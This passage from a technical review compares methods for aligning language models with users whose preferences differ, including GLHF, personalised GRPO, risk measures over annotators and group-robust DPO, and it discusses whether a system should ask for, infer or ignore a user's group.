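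These tests favour methods that use groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose several of the groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before choosing the groups. Nash learning gives everyone the same probabilities, so it can't use group membership. The paper doesn't compare GLHF with other methods that can use it, such as group-robust DPO.

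The more serious limit is that GLHF is suited to choosing among a few options, such as four coffees, rather than writing replies. It stores a probability for every option and can't apply what it learns on one prompt to another. A chatbot has so many possible replies that $R$ would make the guarantee meaningless. The method could help a company choose among a few prepared answers to a common question, but open-ended text would require a different way of representing the policy.

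### Group information in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation, the better-known GRPO, scores several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage: its reward minus the batch's average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Responses with positive advantages become more likely. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead use the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference cluster. If those are 0.3 and 0.1, a response with a reward of 0.4 has an advantage of 1, whatever else is in the batch. When predicting which film a user watched next, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 75.7% of the time with this change and 71.9% without it. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points.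 Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain, so the clusters have to be informative. It is less clear why the change works. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary batches mix different users' rewards and favour the majority, but by their own definition every batch contains responses for a single user preference.

### Risk measures over annotators

A developer can also protect badly served people without naming any groups by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average outcome for the worst-off fraction $\alpha$. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this is the same as choosing the most pessimistic weights when no outcome can count more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal share. CVaR therefore works like group DRO with a limit on how much weight a few people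 can have, and $\alpha$ sets how small a minority can be and still decide the outcome. With nine Anas for every Ben, the religious reply beats the secular one 67% of the time on average. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its score is the average of equal shares of Ana and Ben, or 43%, which is still higher than the secular reply's 27%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the religious reply's score counts only Ben and falls to 12%, so the secular reply wins.

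*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) builds such measures into Nash learning and allows for risk over annotators, prompts or competing responses. Its experiments test risk over competing responses and over groups of prompts that differ in how severe the potential harm is, but not risk over annotators. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy gave a reply that was both preferred and safer 37% of the time, compared with 27% for a similar policy trained on averages. That result may not apply to risk over annotators, because that version needs data on how each annotator would judge the same responses, which few datasets record. *DARC* (2026) applies similar measures when the chatbot picks among several drafts, which avoids retraining but limits the choice to what the model has already written.

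### How the approaches compare

The table also includes the approaches from earlier sections. "Inferred" means the method needs a record of who made each choice, but not of which group they belong to.

| Approach | Must groups be known? | What it protects | One policy or several | What a new user gets | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF or DPO | No | No group in particular | One | The shared policy | Strong minority preferences count for little |
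| Nash learning | No | Average welfare, up to a known factor | One | The shared policy | A minority may get nothing |
| MaxMin-RLHF | No, inferred | Lowest reward of any inferred group | One | The shared policy | Depends on an unobservable zero for each group's reward |
| EM-DPO with min-max regret | No, inferred | Largest regret of any inferred group | One, built from several | The shared policy | Low regret for the wrong groups |
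| SharedRep-RLHF | Yes | Lowest group reward when labels are scarce | One | The shared policy | Shared traits may leave out what a small group wants |
| Group-robust DPO | Yes | Group with the highest preference loss | One, with the group in the prompt | Replies for the group they state | Noisy groups attract the weight |
| GLHF | Yes, and they can overlap | Each group's welfare, compared with its own best fixed choice | One, which varies with memberships | Replies for their memberships | Works only on short, fixed lists of responses |
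| Personalised group relative policy optimisation | Yes, or clustered beforehand | Learning signal for each cluster | One, which varies with the user's profile | Replies for their profile | Uninformative clusters remove the benefit |
| Risk over annotators | No | Worst-off fraction of annotators | One | The shared policy | Needs many people's judgements of the same responses |
| PREC | No, inferred | Users within each cluster | A few | The policy that fits their labels | People between clusters fit none of the policies well |
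| Per-user rewards | No, but needs user records | Each user separately | One reward function per user | An average reward until they supply labels | Too few labels per user |

The last column matters most when choosing between methods that look similar. For example, MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust DPO both aim to protect the worst-off group. Careless annotators distort group-robust DPO wherever the developer sets the zero point of the reward scale, but they distort MaxMin-RLHF only if that choice makes their rewards look low.

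### Asking, inferring or ignoring the group

Separate policies are most valuable when the groups want incompatible things and the system can tell them apart. At $\beta = 1$, the compromise policy leaves Ana and Ben each about 0.25 below their own best penalised reward. If the system gives Ana the policy meant for Ben, she loses 0.83, and if it gives Ben the policy meant for Ana, he loses 1.01. Separate policies therefore help Ana on average only if the system mistakes her for Ben less than about 30% of the time, and help Ben only if it mistakes him for Ana less than about 25% of the time.

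A guess based on one earlier choice just meets this standard. It is wrong for 27% of people like Ana and 12% of people like Ben, so their average losses are 0.22 and 0.12. Most people get exactly what they want, but those the system misjudges lose three or four times as much as they would under the compromise. Before relying on a guess like this, a developer should probably wait for more evidence or let the user correct it.

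Asking users about the preference itself avoids most of these errors. For example, a system could ask, "Would you like replies that draw on your faith?" Asking for the user's religion is more intrusive and less informative, because plenty of religious people would prefer a secular reply. Broad labels can also be nearly useless, as users' countries were in Chidambaram and colleagues' survey experiment.

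Some people won't want to answer. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee study handled this sensibly by keeping respondents who didn't report an attribute in the group of everybody and leaving them out of the groups based on that attribute. A chatbot could do the same, giving people who decline the general policy instead of guessing their group. But the guarantee for everybody is an average, so it doesn't ensure that the people who decline are well served.

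Inference is harder to refuse because users may not know it is happening. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with accounts already have custom instructions, settings and a persistent memory of the user. A system could infer someone's religion or health from such records without asking. Wang and colleagues recommend, in their ethics statement for personalised group relative policy optimisation, that users be able to see their assigned group, change it and opt out. They also suggest training methods that don't collect everyone's preference data in one place.

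The same statement warns that clustering may create or reinforce categories that don't match what people want or how they see themselves. Someone classed as religious might get religious comfort after every piece of bad news, even when they want practical advice. A group label should therefore be a starting point that the conversation can override. GLHF and group-robust DPO don't allow this, because their replies depend only on the recorded memberships and the prompt.

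Ignoring groups is reasonable when one reply can satisfy everybody, as with the film reviews that were both short and positive. Wang and colleagues also argue that consistent behaviour may be better for factual information and safety-critical uses, and that personalising replies about opinions and values could polarise people by showing them less of what others think. I think the case for consistency is strongest where the groups disagree about facts. A user who believes a false claim may well prefer a reply that repeats it, and a policy trained to serve that user's group would learn to repeat it.

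A developer whose model ignores users' groups when replying should still record those groups, with consent, during testing. Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating each preference group separately. In the coffee study, Nash learning gave the population as a whole almost exactly the same welfare as its best fixed choice, with a distortion of 1.005, but it left several groups worse off than a random cup would have. This was visible only in the separate figures for each group.
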